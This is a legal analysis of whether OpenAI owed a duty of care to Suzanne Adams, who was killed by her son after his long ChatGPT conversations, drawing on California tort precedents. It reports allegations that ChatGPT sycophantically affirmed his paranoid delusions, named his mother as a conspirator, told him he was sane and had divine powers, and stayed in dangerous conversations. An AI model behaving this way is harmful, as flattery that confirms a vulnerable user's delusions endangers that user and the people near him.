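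Some of OpenAI's testers felt before the launch that the model was slightly off. The company went ahead because its measurements looked good and the users in a small trial liked the update. It had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but its process for approving releases didn't include a test for it. Its safety tests covered subjects such as suicide but mostly looked for harm by malicious users. Such tests could miss a deluded user, who may think he is under attack rather than ask for help with one.

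For Adams's estate, this is probably the best evidence of what OpenAI knew, because it comes from the company and predates her death. It doesn't prove OpenAI knew that the version Soelberg used was dangerous. The faulty update was in use for less than a week, and his conversations went on for months. OpenAI can say that it found a problem and fixed it quickly. The estate would answer that the company restored an older GPT-4o, which it had never tested for sycophancy as part of a release either. It could add that even an uncommon failure could affect many people, because about 500 million were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

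### Reports of delusional users

On 13 June 2025 *The New York Times* published Kashmir Hill's article about people whose delusions began or worsened while they were talking to ChatGPT. Two of her cases involved violence at home. A woman who believed she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT attacked her husband when he confronted her, and the police charged her with domestic assault. Alexander Taylor, a Florida man with diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, came to believe that OpenAI had killed a being he had met in ChatGPT. He threatened the company's executives in his chats and hit his father. Police shot him dead after he charged at them.

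Hill's article matters more to the Adams suit than anything the psychiatrists had written. Published less than two months before Soelberg killed his mother, it described Taylor, a mentally ill man who lived with a parent, talked to ChatGPT about his delusions and became violent towards his father. OpenAI knew about the article because it gave Hill a statement. The company said that ChatGPT could feel more personal than earlier technologies, especially to vulnerable people, and that it was trying to reduce the ways ChatGPT might reinforce harmful behavior. Taylor's case is closer to Adams's death than any earlier one, but he hit his father in a quarrel about the chatbot, and nothing in the article suggests that ChatGPT had turned him against his father.

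In July, Hamilton Morrin and colleagues posted *Delusions by Design?*, a psychiatric preprint based largely on press and online accounts of such users. Hill's article also prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on sycophancy at OpenAI, dated 30 July.

*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, which OpenAI published on 4 August, acknowledged instances, which it called rare, where GPT-4o had failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Sources disagree on whether the killing took place on 3 or 5 August, so the post appeared either a day after it or a day before. The order matters less because OpenAI was describing failures it had already noticed.

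### Delusion, self-harm and violence as separate risks

When Judge Seeborg compared the two estates' claims, he pointed out that evidence about one risk does not automatically show that OpenAI could foresee another. The timeline below groups events before or around the killing by the risk they concern.

| Date | Event | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Østergaard suggests that chatbots may feed delusions | Delusion |
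| October 2023 | Chail's sentencing in London | Delusion, violence |
| 8 May 2024 | OpenAI allegedly replaces its refusals on self-harm | Self-harm |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o, allegedly after hurried tests | Mainly catastrophic misuse |
| December 2024 | Texas families sue Character.AI | Self-harm, violence |
| 12 February 2025 | OpenAI allegedly stops treating self-harm as disallowed content | Self-harm |
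| 25–29 April 2025 | OpenAI releases and withdraws the sycophantic update | Harmful agreement in general |
| 2 May 2025 | OpenAI explains what it missed | Mental health, anger, impulsive acts |
| 13 June 2025 | Hill's article in *The New York Times* | Delusion, violence |
| July 2025 | Morrin's preprint and the Georgetown brief | Delusion |
| 4 August 2025 | OpenAI admits that GPT-4o missed signs of delusion | Delusion |

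OpenAI had known about the risk of self-harm the longest. The Raines say that ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm from its launch in 2022, so the company must have seen the danger by then. By the summer of 2025 it also knew about the risk of delusion. The evidence that it could foresee violence consists of a few incidents, two of them involving other companies' chatbots, and a phrase about "fueling anger".

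One passage in OpenAI's rules may help show that the company could foresee users harming other people. The Raines allege that from February 2025 OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm". Adams's estate also quotes the words "imminent real-world harm" when it alleges that OpenAI told the model to stay in dangerous conversations. Whoever wrote those words was thinking about what might happen outside the chat. But the Raines cite the instruction as part of a change to the rules on suicide, and it is unclear whether OpenAI was also thinking about attacks on other people.

 

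A judge who asks only about the general kind of harm could find that these incidents made violence by a deluded user foreseeable. A jury would have much less evidence for deciding what OpenAI should have done about the risk.

### The October 2025 figures

OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of serious mental illness almost three months after the killing. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), dated 27 October, estimates that 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million. At that number of users, 0.07 percent is 560,000 people.

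The coordination petition gives a lower total of over 700 million weekly users for August 2025, including 67.7 million in the United States. If the same share of users showed such signs then, that would be about 490,000 people a week, including about 47,000 in the United States.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Out of 700 million | Out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 490,000 | 560,000 |
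| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,050,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,050,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Danger to other people | No estimate | – | – |

These numbers are rough. OpenAI warned that they might change materially, that the categories overlap, and that searching for something so rare will wrongly flag some healthy people. The figures also do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since any group of several hundred million people includes many with psychosis.

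These figures are weak evidence of what OpenAI knew in August because the company may not have counted until later. In the same post, it announced that it would add mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models, which suggests that those tests had not covered psychosis. The estate can still use the figures to argue about what OpenAI *should* have known, because the company already held the conversations and a count in the spring would probably have found hundreds of thousands of such users too.

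The rules of evidence may limit how the estates use the rest of the post, which describes improvements to ChatGPT. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code prevents a plaintiff from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence, but the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the section does not apply to strict liability. The federal rule also covers product defects, so Adams's estate may be able to present evidence of improvements that Soelberg's estate cannot. Neither rule applies to what OpenAI did and wrote in April and May 2025, before the deaths in Old Greenwich.

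### The signals in Soelberg's chats

The general evidence tells a jury what OpenAI might have expected from some of its users. Soelberg's own conversations contained more specific signs of danger, if the estates describe them accurately:

- **Persecution.** ChatGPT allegedly told him that delivery drivers, shop workers, police officers and friends were agents working against him, and that names on soda cans were threats from his "adversary circle".
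- **A particular enemy.** He said that his mother had tried to poison him, and ChatGPT allegedly told him that she was watching him. She lived in the same house.
- **A threat to his life.** ChatGPT allegedly listed more than ten attempts to kill him. Someone who believes this may think that violence is self-defense.
- **Grandiosity.** It told him that he had divine powers and that his enemies were "terrified of what happens if you succeed". It also told him that he had "awakened" it into consciousness.
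- **Doubts about his sanity.** He asked ChatGPT whether he was ill, according to Hagens Berman.
- **A possible sign of suicide.** Adams's estate alleges that he hoped to rejoin ChatGPT in an "afterlife", as Courthouse News reported, though it is unclear whether he told ChatGPT so.

Soelberg's belief about his mother is the most important because it turns a general danger into a danger to one person. In *The Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), a UCLA student, Damon Thompson, heard voices and believed that other students were insulting him. A teaching assistant testified that Thompson had often identified Katherine Rosen as one of them. A member of the university's response team became concerned when she learned that he had singled out a specific student, and staff began trying to arrange a meeting. Thompson attacked Rosen the next day.

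UCLA had other warnings that are missing from Soelberg's public chats. Thompson had told a psychiatrist that he thought about harming people, and he had pushed another resident of his dormitory. The California Supreme Court decided only that the university owed its students a duty, not whether it had been careless. Whether it was careless depends partly on whether it had information showing that the attacker was a foreseeable threat, according to the law firm Haight Brown & Bonesteel. Still, the case suggests that people trained to assess such risks take notice when a paranoid person settles on a particular enemy.

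Nobody outside OpenAI appears to know whether an employee or an automated system noticed any of this. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems tracked their son's messages about self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that they also allege the company could flag messages for human review and already blocked requests for copyrighted material. A system that looks for talk of suicide or requests for help with an attack might easily miss a man who says his mother is poisoning him. OpenAI's internal records for the account would show whether anything was flagged, so the estate needs those records as well as the chats. A flag would be evidence that the company knew about Soelberg in particular. Without one, the estate has to argue that a reasonable company would have built a system to catch him.

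### OpenAI's best answer

OpenAI can argue that very few deluded people attack anyone. A 2009 review by Seena Fazel and colleagues found that about 0.3 percent of people with schizophrenia or another psychosis had committed a homicide. That was many times the rate in the general population, but substance abuse accounted for much of the additional risk of violence. A company that treated every paranoid user as a potential killer would almost always be wrong, and would insult people who needed help and perhaps drive them away.

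The scientific evidence was also limited, and it still is. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, published in 2026, found only seven articles on "AI psychosis". Six were conceptual, and the other tested chatbots on simulated users. A viewpoint from December 2025, *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, explicitly makes no causal claims. OpenAI can argue that it could not have been certain of a causal link before the killing, since psychiatrists were still this cautious afterward.

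The estate does not have to show that OpenAI was certain of the danger. A company may have to guard against a danger before researchers have proved how it works, particularly if the precaution would be a small burden. The rarity of a harm is also less of an excuse when a product has hundreds of millions of users. If, purely for illustration, one in ten thousand of the 490,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania attacked somebody, there would be 49 attacks. Some would have happened without ChatGPT, but a reasonable company would want to know how many.

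OpenAI also argues that a general risk does not identify a victim. This is a serious objection to any claim that it should have warned Adams, since a company cannot warn somebody it does not know is in danger, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that it designed ChatGPT carelessly. The truck driver in *Cabral* could not have known who would hit his trailer. In *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that employers owed a duty to people who lived with their workers and might breathe in asbestos brought home on clothing. The employers did not need to know who those people were, because close and regular contact at home made the danger foreseeable. The comparison is limited because asbestos exposure does not involve a person deciding to hurt someone, but the people a paranoid user lives with are also an obvious group to worry about.

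OpenAI's position is strongest for May 2024, when it released GPT-4o. It can cite the lack of reported cases involving ChatGPT at the time, and it later wrote that people had not yet been using the chatbot for deeply personal advice as much as they did in 2025. By mid-June 2025, it had withdrawn an update that it said fueled anger, and had answered a reporter's questions about deluded users, two of whom had attacked relatives. The estate will find it easier to prove that OpenAI was careless in leaving GPT-4o largely unchanged that summer than in releasing it the year before.

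## Whether OpenAI owed Adams a duty not to create the danger

To win a negligence claim, Suzanne Adams's estate must persuade a judge that OpenAI owed her a duty of care, even if evidence shows that the company could foresee violence by deluded users. Because duty is a question of law, a judge can decide it on a demurrer, before the estate sees the complete chat logs. If California law governs, the decision depends largely on whether the judge thinks OpenAI created a danger to Adams or only failed to protect her from her son.

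### The general duty and its limit

Section 1714 of California's Civil Code, which dates from 1872, makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. The injured person does not need a contract or any other connection with the defendant. A driver owes care to strangers on the road, and OpenAI could likewise owe it to people who have never used ChatGPT.

In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (Kruger, 2021), three athletes sued two sports bodies for failing to protect them from a coach who sexually abused them when they were teenagers. The California Supreme Court held that that general duty applies only to a defendant that created the risk or made the plaintiff's position worse. Anyone else can usually walk past a drowning stranger or a mugging without being liable. The main exception is a special relationship, such as a college's with its students, which gives the victim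 a right to expect protection or gives the defendant some control over the attacker.

The athletes also asked the court to find a duty by weighing the policy factors in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). The court refused because judges can use those factors to limit an existing duty, but not to create a duty to protect someone from a third person.

The outcome of the Adams suit may therefore depend on whether OpenAI created or increased the danger. If it did, the judge presumes a duty, and OpenAI needs strong policy reasons for an exception. If it did not, the estate has to show a special relationship, such as the one between a therapist and a dangerous patient in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976). Without one, the negligence claim fails even if the killing was foreseeable and OpenAI could easily have prevented it.

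Calling OpenAI's fault an omission does not settle whether it owed Adams a duty. Kruger wrote that the old distinction between "misfeasance" (acting badly) and "nonfeasance" (failing to act) is imprecise, and that courts should ask whether the defendant's entire conduct created a risk. A carmaker that leaves out the brakes has failed to act, but it has also sold a dangerous car. Likewise, a company can create a risk by releasing a chatbot without a safeguard.

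This can still be a case about creating a danger, rather than failing to protect, even though someone else committed the crime. *Brown* discusses *Palma v. U.S. Industrial Fasteners* (1984), in which a company left a truck unsecured in a high-crime area and a thief later hurt somebody with it. The company could owe a duty because its carelessness had increased the chance of that happening. But car owners are not ordinarily liable for what thieves do, so the plaintiff needed special circumstances. OpenAI will say that most people who talk to ChatGPT about their fears, like most parked cars, pose little danger to others.

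### Whether ChatGPT added to the danger

The estate's best allegation is that ChatGPT, in an exchange about a printer, linked Soelberg's mother to a supposed surveillance plot. If that is true, ChatGPT gave a paranoid man a new reason to fear the woman he lived with. Its alleged assurances that he was sane and had survived attempts on his life would have made the accusation more frightening and easier to believe.

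On this account, ChatGPT made Adams worse off. Her son had already been ill for years when he heard from ChatGPT, which he trusted, that she was part of a conspiracy. OpenAI's alleged changes to the model's instructions on false premises and dangerous conversations were decisions about how the product should behave, so they are hard to describe as merely failing to act.

OpenAI's answer is that the danger existed before ChatGPT was involved. Soelberg was unwell long before 2025, and he was the one who said that his mother had tried to poison him, while ChatGPT responded to what he typed. OpenAI has some support in a footnote in *Brown*, under which a defendant may be more involved than a chance spectator and still play no meaningful part in exposing the plaintiff to harm.

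The company can also cite *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a decision of the federal appeals court that covers California. A man had died after buying heroin laced with fentanyl from someone he met on a discussion website. The court, applying California law, held that the site's recommendations and notifications had not created the risk, since they handled all users' posts alike. OpenAI could say that it likewise offers everyone the same general-purpose tool. The comparison fails because ChatGPT wrote the reply about the printer itself, whereas the website passed on messages between its users.

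The traditional reasons for the no-duty rule do not fit OpenAI well either. Kruger mentions people's freedom to decide whether to help a stranger, and the difficulty of choosing whom to blame when any of fifty people could have attempted a rescue. Unlike one of fifty onlookers, OpenAI supplied the other party to the conversation, and it did so for money or in the hope of making money.

On a demurrer, where the judge assumes the printer exchange happened as alleged, the created-risk argument looks stronger than OpenAI's. It could weaken later if the logs show that Soelberg had accused his mother many times before ChatGPT mentioned her, because a judge might then conclude that the danger already existed and the chatbot added little to it.

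The judge may also treat parts of the complaint differently. Writing accusations about Adams was an act by ChatGPT, so it belongs under section 1714. An allegation that OpenAI should have alerted the police or contacted Adams would need some further basis, because it concerns a failure to rescue her. Telling the model to keep a dangerous conversation going falls between the two, though the estate can fairly call it part of the design.

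Justice Cuéllar, who agreed with the result in *Brown*, warned in a separate opinion that the line between a defendant who stands by and one who creates a risk can be subtle and hard to apply. He thought true bystanders are probably rare among defendants. That view favors the estate, but only the majority opinion binds lower courts.

### The *Rowland* factors

If the judge finds that OpenAI created a risk, the company can still ask for an exception under *Rowland*. The judge would then weigh seven considerations across a whole category of cases, not just this one. The category might be chatbot makers whose products affirm a user's delusions about another person, who then gets hurt.

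To show that the harm was foreseeable, the estate can point to the sycophantic update of April 2025 and the report about Alexander Taylor. OpenAI can point to how rarely deluded users attack anyone, but the judge asks only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so this factor probably favors the estate.

**Certainty of injury.** Adams is dead, so OpenAI has little to argue on this factor. Courts give it the most weight when a plaintiff might exaggerate an intangible injury, such as emotional distress.

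OpenAI's case is strongest on the closeness of the connection between its conduct and Adams's death. After ChatGPT's last message, her son decided to kill her. Very few people who receive bad advice commit murder, and he might have killed her without ChatGPT. The estate would reply that confirming a paranoid man's suspicions about his mother is careless precisely because he might react violently. *Brown* supports this reply by citing a principle from the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law. When a third person's misconduct is one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless, the resulting harm is ordinarily within the scope of liability. It therefore matters a good deal whether the judge sees the danger as giving wrong answers or as telling a deluded man that a particular person is his enemy.

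**Moral blame.** California judges assess moral blame partly by who controlled the risk and who profited from it. OpenAI did both, and Adams had no way to control the risk. Nobody suggests that OpenAI wanted her to die, and the company can point out that it withdrew the April update within days and was working with mental health clinicians. It would look considerably more blameworthy if the estate proved the allegation that Sam Altman hurried GPT-4o to market over his safety team's objections.

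**Preventing future harm.** OpenAI can change the model for everyone at once, which no user or relative can do. Liability to bystanders may also be needed because, unlike users, they can't respond to a flattering chatbot by cancelling a subscription. OpenAI might answer that it is already improving ChatGPT and that legislators are better placed than juries to set standards. California passed a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025, but its safety protocol covers suicide and self-harm, and it does little for people whom a user might attack.

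**Burden and consequences for the community.** The two sides would probably disagree most about this factor. People constantly tell ChatGPT about their relatives, and some are right when they say that a husband is tracking them or that somebody is drugging them. A chatbot that treated every such story as a delusion could fail victims of abuse. OpenAI could also cite *Castaneda v. Olsher* (2007), which *Brown* describes. A man injured in a gang shooting at his mobile home park argued that the landlord should not have rented to suspected gang members. The California Supreme Court found no such duty, partly because it would lead landlords to discriminate by race, family or appearance. OpenAI could similarly argue that a duty to Adams would lead it to exclude people who seem mentally ill.

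The estate can avoid much of this by arguing for a narrower duty. ChatGPT could have said that a blinking light on a printer is normal and that it had no evidence about Soelberg's mother, without deciding whether he was ill or she was innocent. A woman whose husband really is tracking her loses nothing if a chatbot helps her check for a device without claiming to know that he planted one. If OpenAI used to require the model to reject false premises, it presumably found the burden acceptable then. The narrower duty seems workable, although judging which premises are false is harder in a conversation about family than in one about geography.

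**Insurance.** OpenAI is a large company that can buy cover or spread the cost among its customers, while Adams could hardly have insured herself against harm from her son's use of a chatbot. But *The Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that insurers were reluctant to give AI companies full cover for claims that might run to billions of dollars. Insurers are probably not worried mainly about the cost of occasional killings, because they also have to consider suicides, copyright claims and much else.

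The closeness of the connection and the burden on the community are the factors most likely to win OpenAI an exception. The other factors either favor the estate or make little difference.

### Decisions about injured outsiders

Courts have often decided whether a company is liable to someone it had no dealings with. Six decisions are useful here, though one, *Merrill v. Navegar*, did not decide whether the company owed a duty.

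| Decision | Defendant | Outsider | What came between them | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) | Radio station | A driver | Listeners racing for a prize | Yes |
| *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016) | Companies using asbestos | Workers' households | Workers bringing fibers home | Yes |
| *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023) | Employer | Worker's wife | Worker's alleged COVID-19 infection | No |
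| *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001) | Gun maker | Office shooting victims | Gunman's crime | Not decided |
| *Modisette v. Apple* (2018) | Phone maker | Family in another car | Driver using FaceTime | No |
| *James v. Meow Media* (2002) | Makers of games, a film and websites | Three students | School shooting by a 14-year-old | No |

*Weirum* is the estate's closest precedent for liability based on words. A Los Angeles radio station with many teenage listeners broadcast the movements of a disc jockey who was driving around the city, and gave cash to the first person to reach him. Two teenagers chased the disc jockey in separate cars at up to 80 miles an hour, and one of them forced another driver onto the center divider, killing him. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station. It reasoned that the station had created the risk by running the contest, so it could owe the dead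 man a duty without having any relationship with him. The court also rejected the argument that stores would become liable for accidents on the way to their sales, because those sales do not involve a live chase through traffic.

In *Weirum*, the station encouraged the behavior that killed the driver. The public chats do not show ChatGPT encouraging Soelberg to attack his mother, and his act was deliberate, while the teenagers were reckless. But *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a later decision that narrowed *Weirum*, may help the estate. A California appeals court rejected a suit over a young man's suicide after he had listened to Ozzy Osbourne's records, partly because Osbourne had not interacted with particular listeners or urged them on in real time. ChatGPT answered Soelberg message by message for months, so that reason does not protect OpenAI.

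*Kesner* helps with a different problem, how far removed OpenAI is from the people around its users. Johnny Kesner often stayed with an uncle who worked with asbestos at Abex, and Lynne Haver lived with a railway worker. According to California Courts' copy of the opinion, Kesner's case ended at the start of trial because an earlier decision had denied any duty to workers' families. The California Supreme Court disagreed with that decision. Horvitz & Levy's *Supreme Court finds duty to protect third persons from take-home asbestos exposure* (2016) quotes a passage in which the court described workers as "vectors" for the asbestos.

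In *Kesner*, the court limited the duty to members of a worker's household, as Locke Lord's *Employers and Premises Owners Owe Duty to Prevent Take-Home Asbestos Exposure* (2016) explains. A similar limit would include Adams, since she lived with the user and was a subject of his conversations. *Kesner* is also an answer to OpenAI's point that it had no relationship with her, because the court said that it had never required a relationship before holding a defendant responsible for injuries caused by its own conduct. Kruger repeated that passage in *Brown*.

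Under *Kesner*, Adams's status as an outsider need not defeat her claim. But the workers in that case did not choose to kill anyone, so it does not show that Soelberg's choice to kill is irrelevant.

*Kuciemba* shows that a claim can fail even when the harm is foreseeable and the injured person lives with the defendant's employee. Robert Kuciemba's employer allegedly broke a San Francisco health order by bringing in workers who might have been exposed to COVID-19. He became infected, and his wife fell seriously ill. The California Supreme Court accepted that infection at home was foreseeable but made an exception to section 1714 because the virus was everywhere, employers had limited control over it, and millions of people might sue. The court also feared that essential businesses would close or take extreme precautions.

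OpenAI will emphasize the number of potential plaintiffs, since ChatGPT has far more users than California has workers and most users live with or near somebody. But violent attacks by users whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged appear to be rare, unlike the common illness in *Kuciemba*, and each leaves a police record and usually a chat log. A court can trace an accusation to ChatGPT much more easily than it can trace a virus to a workplace. On this point the Adams suit is closer to *Kesner*, although a broader duty to monitor every user for signs of danger would bring it closer to *Kuciemba*.

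*Merrill* gives OpenAI little support for a general rule that manufacturers owe nothing to victims of crime, even though the manufacturer won. After a gunman killed eight people in a San Francisco office building in 1993, survivors and relatives sued the maker of two of his guns. The California Supreme Court ruled for the gun maker because a state statute then protected gun makers from this kind of product claim. A lower appeals court had found a duty not to increase the risk beyond what guns already posed. The Supreme Court reversed that decision but did not reject the theory under ordinary negligence law. Legislators repealed the statute in 2002.

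One part of *Merrill* could still matter. The survivors argued that the company's advertising appealed to criminals, but they had no evidence that the gunman had seen it. Adams's estate has evidence that Soelberg read ChatGPT's replies, because he filmed himself reading them.

*Modisette* is the more serious obstacle. On Christmas Eve 2014, a driver in Texas was using Apple's FaceTime when he hit the Modisette family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Her parents said Apple had designed technology to block such use at driving speed but had failed to install it. Ruling on a demurrer, a California appeals court found that Apple owed no duty, mainly because the connection between its design and the crash was too weak and because a duty would burden Apple and the many people who use phones harmlessly. Trial judges in California must normally follow published decisions of the state's appeals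 courts, so the judge in the Adams suit would have to distinguish *Modisette* or apply it.

The estate can reasonably distinguish the Modisettes' case. Apple supplied a means of making video calls, and the driver's inattention was his own, not the result of false information from FaceTime. ChatGPT allegedly made a false statement about a particular person to someone who was already afraid of her. But if the estate mainly argues that OpenAI had better safeguards available and did not use them, its case will be much more like the Modisettes' and may fail for the same reason.

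*James* came from a federal appeals court applying Kentucky law, so it does not bind a California judge. Parents of students killed at Heath High School in 1997 blamed video games, a film and pornographic websites for the gunman's actions. The court found no duty because such a violent response was not reasonably foreseeable. It observed that hardly any of the millions of people who play shooting games shoot their classmates. OpenAI can likewise argue that hardly any of the people who confide in chatbots kill someone. But the game makers sold every player the same game and knew nothing about the gunman, while ChatGPT wrote its replies specifically for Soelberg, using what he had told it about his mother.

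Vandana Joshi, who is suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting on behalf of Tiru Chabba's estate, tries to avoid the problem with another theory. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that one of Joshi's claims is negligent entrustment, which usually applies to people who lend something dangerous, such as a car, to someone unfit to use it. Joshi argues that OpenAI could have suspended or restricted the gunman's account.

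Negligent entrustment could appeal to Adams's estate because it treats supplying the product as the wrongful act, so the victim needs no relationship with the supplier. The estate has not brought this claim. It would have to show that OpenAI knew or should have known that Soelberg in particular was unfit to use ChatGPT, which depends on what the company's systems detected about his account.

### The school districts' suits against social media companies

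Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that in November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive claims by four school districts against Meta, Google, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, agreeing with the trial judge that the districts could not sue for negligence or nuisance. The districts, in California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island, wanted to recover the cost of dealing with students whose mental health the platforms had allegedly damaged. *California court questions schools districts' bid to recover social media costs* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that at the August hearing the judges questioned whether negligence law lets a plaintiff recover expenses arising from harm to other people.

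OpenAI may cite the ruling as a recent rejection of claims by people who did not use a product, but the trial judge's reasoning helps it less than that description suggests. In *Opinion and Order re (1) Defendants’ Demurrer to Certain School District Complaints* (2024), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court relied mainly on the economic loss rule, which generally prevents a plaintiff from suing in negligence over financial loss alone. Financial losses spread easily from one person to another. If public schools could recover, Kuhl reasoned, private schools, colleges and employers might bring similar claims, and the effects of addiction could continue for years.

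None of this fits Adams's case well. Her estate is suing over the killing of one person at a known place and time. In October 2023, Kuhl had also allowed personal injury claims by individual users to continue, so she did not think social media companies were immune from negligence law in general.

Two parts of her order are more useful to OpenAI. She wrote that the law usually compensates the direct victim of carelessness and not others affected by that person's injury, "especially" when the others have suffered no physical harm. OpenAI could argue that Soelberg was the direct victim and Adams was only affected by his injury. The word "especially" leaves some room for that argument, since it doesn't limit the rule to people who were physically unharmed, but Adams's death was an injury of her own.

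In the other passage, the school board of Brevard County, Florida, alleged that a student had ripped a bathroom sink from the wall, and blamed students' use of social media for such damage. The economic loss rule did not cover this physical harm to an outsider's property, but Kuhl still rejected the claim, saying that the link was too remote or that Section 230, the federal statute protecting online services, barred it. OpenAI can point to the same chain from a product to a troubled user to a violent act.

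The causal link is weaker in the sink case, though. The board claimed generally that social media had caused students to misbehave, and did not allege that an app had given the student a grievance against the sink or the school, whereas Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT made accusations about the person its user killed. Kuhl was also discussing causation when she called the link remote, so the passage gives little guidance on whether a duty exists when the link is clear. Unless the appeals court ruled more broadly, its decision should not prevent a claim over a person's death.

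A federal court has been more receptive even to the schools' claims for their losses. In its *MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California mostly rejected the companies' argument that the harm was too remote, and described negligence as a flexible way to deal with new means of causing harm. In February 2026 the judge refused to dismiss a Kentucky district's claims, which moved the litigation closer to trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026). More than 1,000 other districts had made similar claims. The federal judge was applying the laws of several states, and she too thought that Section 230 and the First Amendment significantly limited what the schools could recover.

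### What commentators have said

Most legal commentary on chatbots concerns users, and few writers seem to have examined the duty to non-users in detail. When the bank filed its suit, Daily Journal's *Estate sues OpenAI, Microsoft over alleged ChatGPT role in killing* (2025) treated responsibility for violence by third parties as a new question for AI developers.

Some earlier work supports a duty to outsiders. In a 2024 RAND report, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that AI developers face significant liability when third parties misuse their models, particularly if the developers neglect leading safety practices. They also thought the law was uncertain and expected it to differ between states. They were mainly concerned with large-scale damage caused by someone using a model as a tool. Soelberg did not ask for help with a crime, so Adams's estate needs to extend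 the argument from misuse to a model's harmful influence on its user.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who often defends limits on internet companies' liability, presented the opposing view in *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"* (2024). He called Kuhl's conclusion obvious and objected to blaming social media for problems among young people that have many overlapping causes. A similar objection applies to Soelberg, whose troubles began long before he used ChatGPT. The objection is stronger as an argument about causation than about duty, because a company can owe a duty not to worsen a problem it did not start.

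Gregory Keating, a professor of law and philosophy at the University of Southern California, argues in *Putting “Duty” Back on Track* that *Rowland* and other cases showed that making people responsible for all foreseeable harm can demand more than they can bear. He thinks the two steps in *Brown* offer a way out of the resulting confusion. His worry about foreseeability supports OpenAI, which could hardly be responsible for everything that hundreds of millions of users might foreseeably do. But the first step in *Brown* already reduces that burden, because the court considers what the defendant itself contributed. For Adams's estate, the most valuable evidence on that question would be a log showing who first brought her into the supposed conspiracy.

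## Whether OpenAI had to warn someone or step in

If a judge decides that OpenAI did not create or increase the danger to Suzanne Adams, her estate will have to prove the special relationship that *Brown* requires. OpenAI had no dealings with Adams, so the estate will have to rely on the company's dealings with Soelberg and will probably cite *Tarasoff*.

### What *Tarasoff* requires

The Supreme Court of California decided *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* in 1976. Tatiana Tarasoff's parents had sued after Prosenjit Poddar killed her in October 1969. They alleged that in August Poddar had told Lawrence Moore, his psychologist at a university hospital, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. Moore wanted him committed for observation and asked the campus police to help. Officers detained Poddar, decided he was rational and released him after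 he promised to stay away from Tatiana. Moore's superior then told staff to do nothing more, and nobody warned Tatiana or her parents.

The trial judge dismissed the suit on a demurrer, but the California Supreme Court revived the claim that the therapists should have warned her. In earlier California decisions recognizing a duty to protect others, the defendant had a special relationship with both the dangerous person and the victim, but the court held that the therapists' relationship with Poddar was enough. It compared the therapists to doctors who are liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease.

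The duty arises when a therapist decides that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or when a competent therapist would have. The American Psychiatric Association objected that such predictions are wrong more often than right. The court replied that therapists need only the ordinary skill of their profession, and that a mistake visible only in hindsight is not negligence. According to the parents, Poddar's therapists had predicted the killing. Justice Mosk agreed with the result for that reason alone and would not have made therapists liable for failing to predict violence.

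Poddar had not named Tatiana, but the therapists could easily have worked out whom he meant. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a boy who had threatened to kill some young child in his neighborhood, and he then did so. The same court found that the county had no duty to warn, because no particular child was identifiable and a general warning would have done little good.

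Depending on the circumstances, a therapist may then have to warn the victim, tell someone likely to pass the warning on, call the police, or take some other reasonable step. Calling the police is not always enough, since Moore had done that and the claim against him survived.

California's legislature narrowed the duty in 1985. Under section 43.92 of the Civil Code, a psychotherapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. The section does not mention technology companies, but a judge is unlikely to expect more foresight from OpenAI than from a psychiatrist.

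### How far OpenAI resembles a therapist

The relationship is the hardest element for Adams's estate to prove. Soelberg spent hundreds of hours with ChatGPT, told it his fears and, according to his own estate, asked it for a clinical evaluation. OpenAI held all those messages, a fuller record of his thoughts than most therapists have of a patient's. But nobody at the company agreed to treat him. Therapists choose their patients, see a limited number and are trained to assess them. In *Nally*, the court refused to treat pastors like psychiatrists, even though the pastors knew of a recent suicide attempt.

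*Tarasoff* also contains a holding that helps OpenAI. The campus police had detained Poddar and knew that a psychologist wanted him hospitalized, yet the court found they had no duty to warn Tatiana because they had no special relationship with either of them. So proof that an OpenAI employee had read Soelberg's chats would not be enough by itself. The estate would have to show that months of personal conversation made the company more like the psychologist than the officers. The estate's best evidence is probably the mock medical report, in which ChatGPT took on a clinician's role. Even with that evidence, finding that OpenAI had a duty would greatly extend *Tarasoff*.

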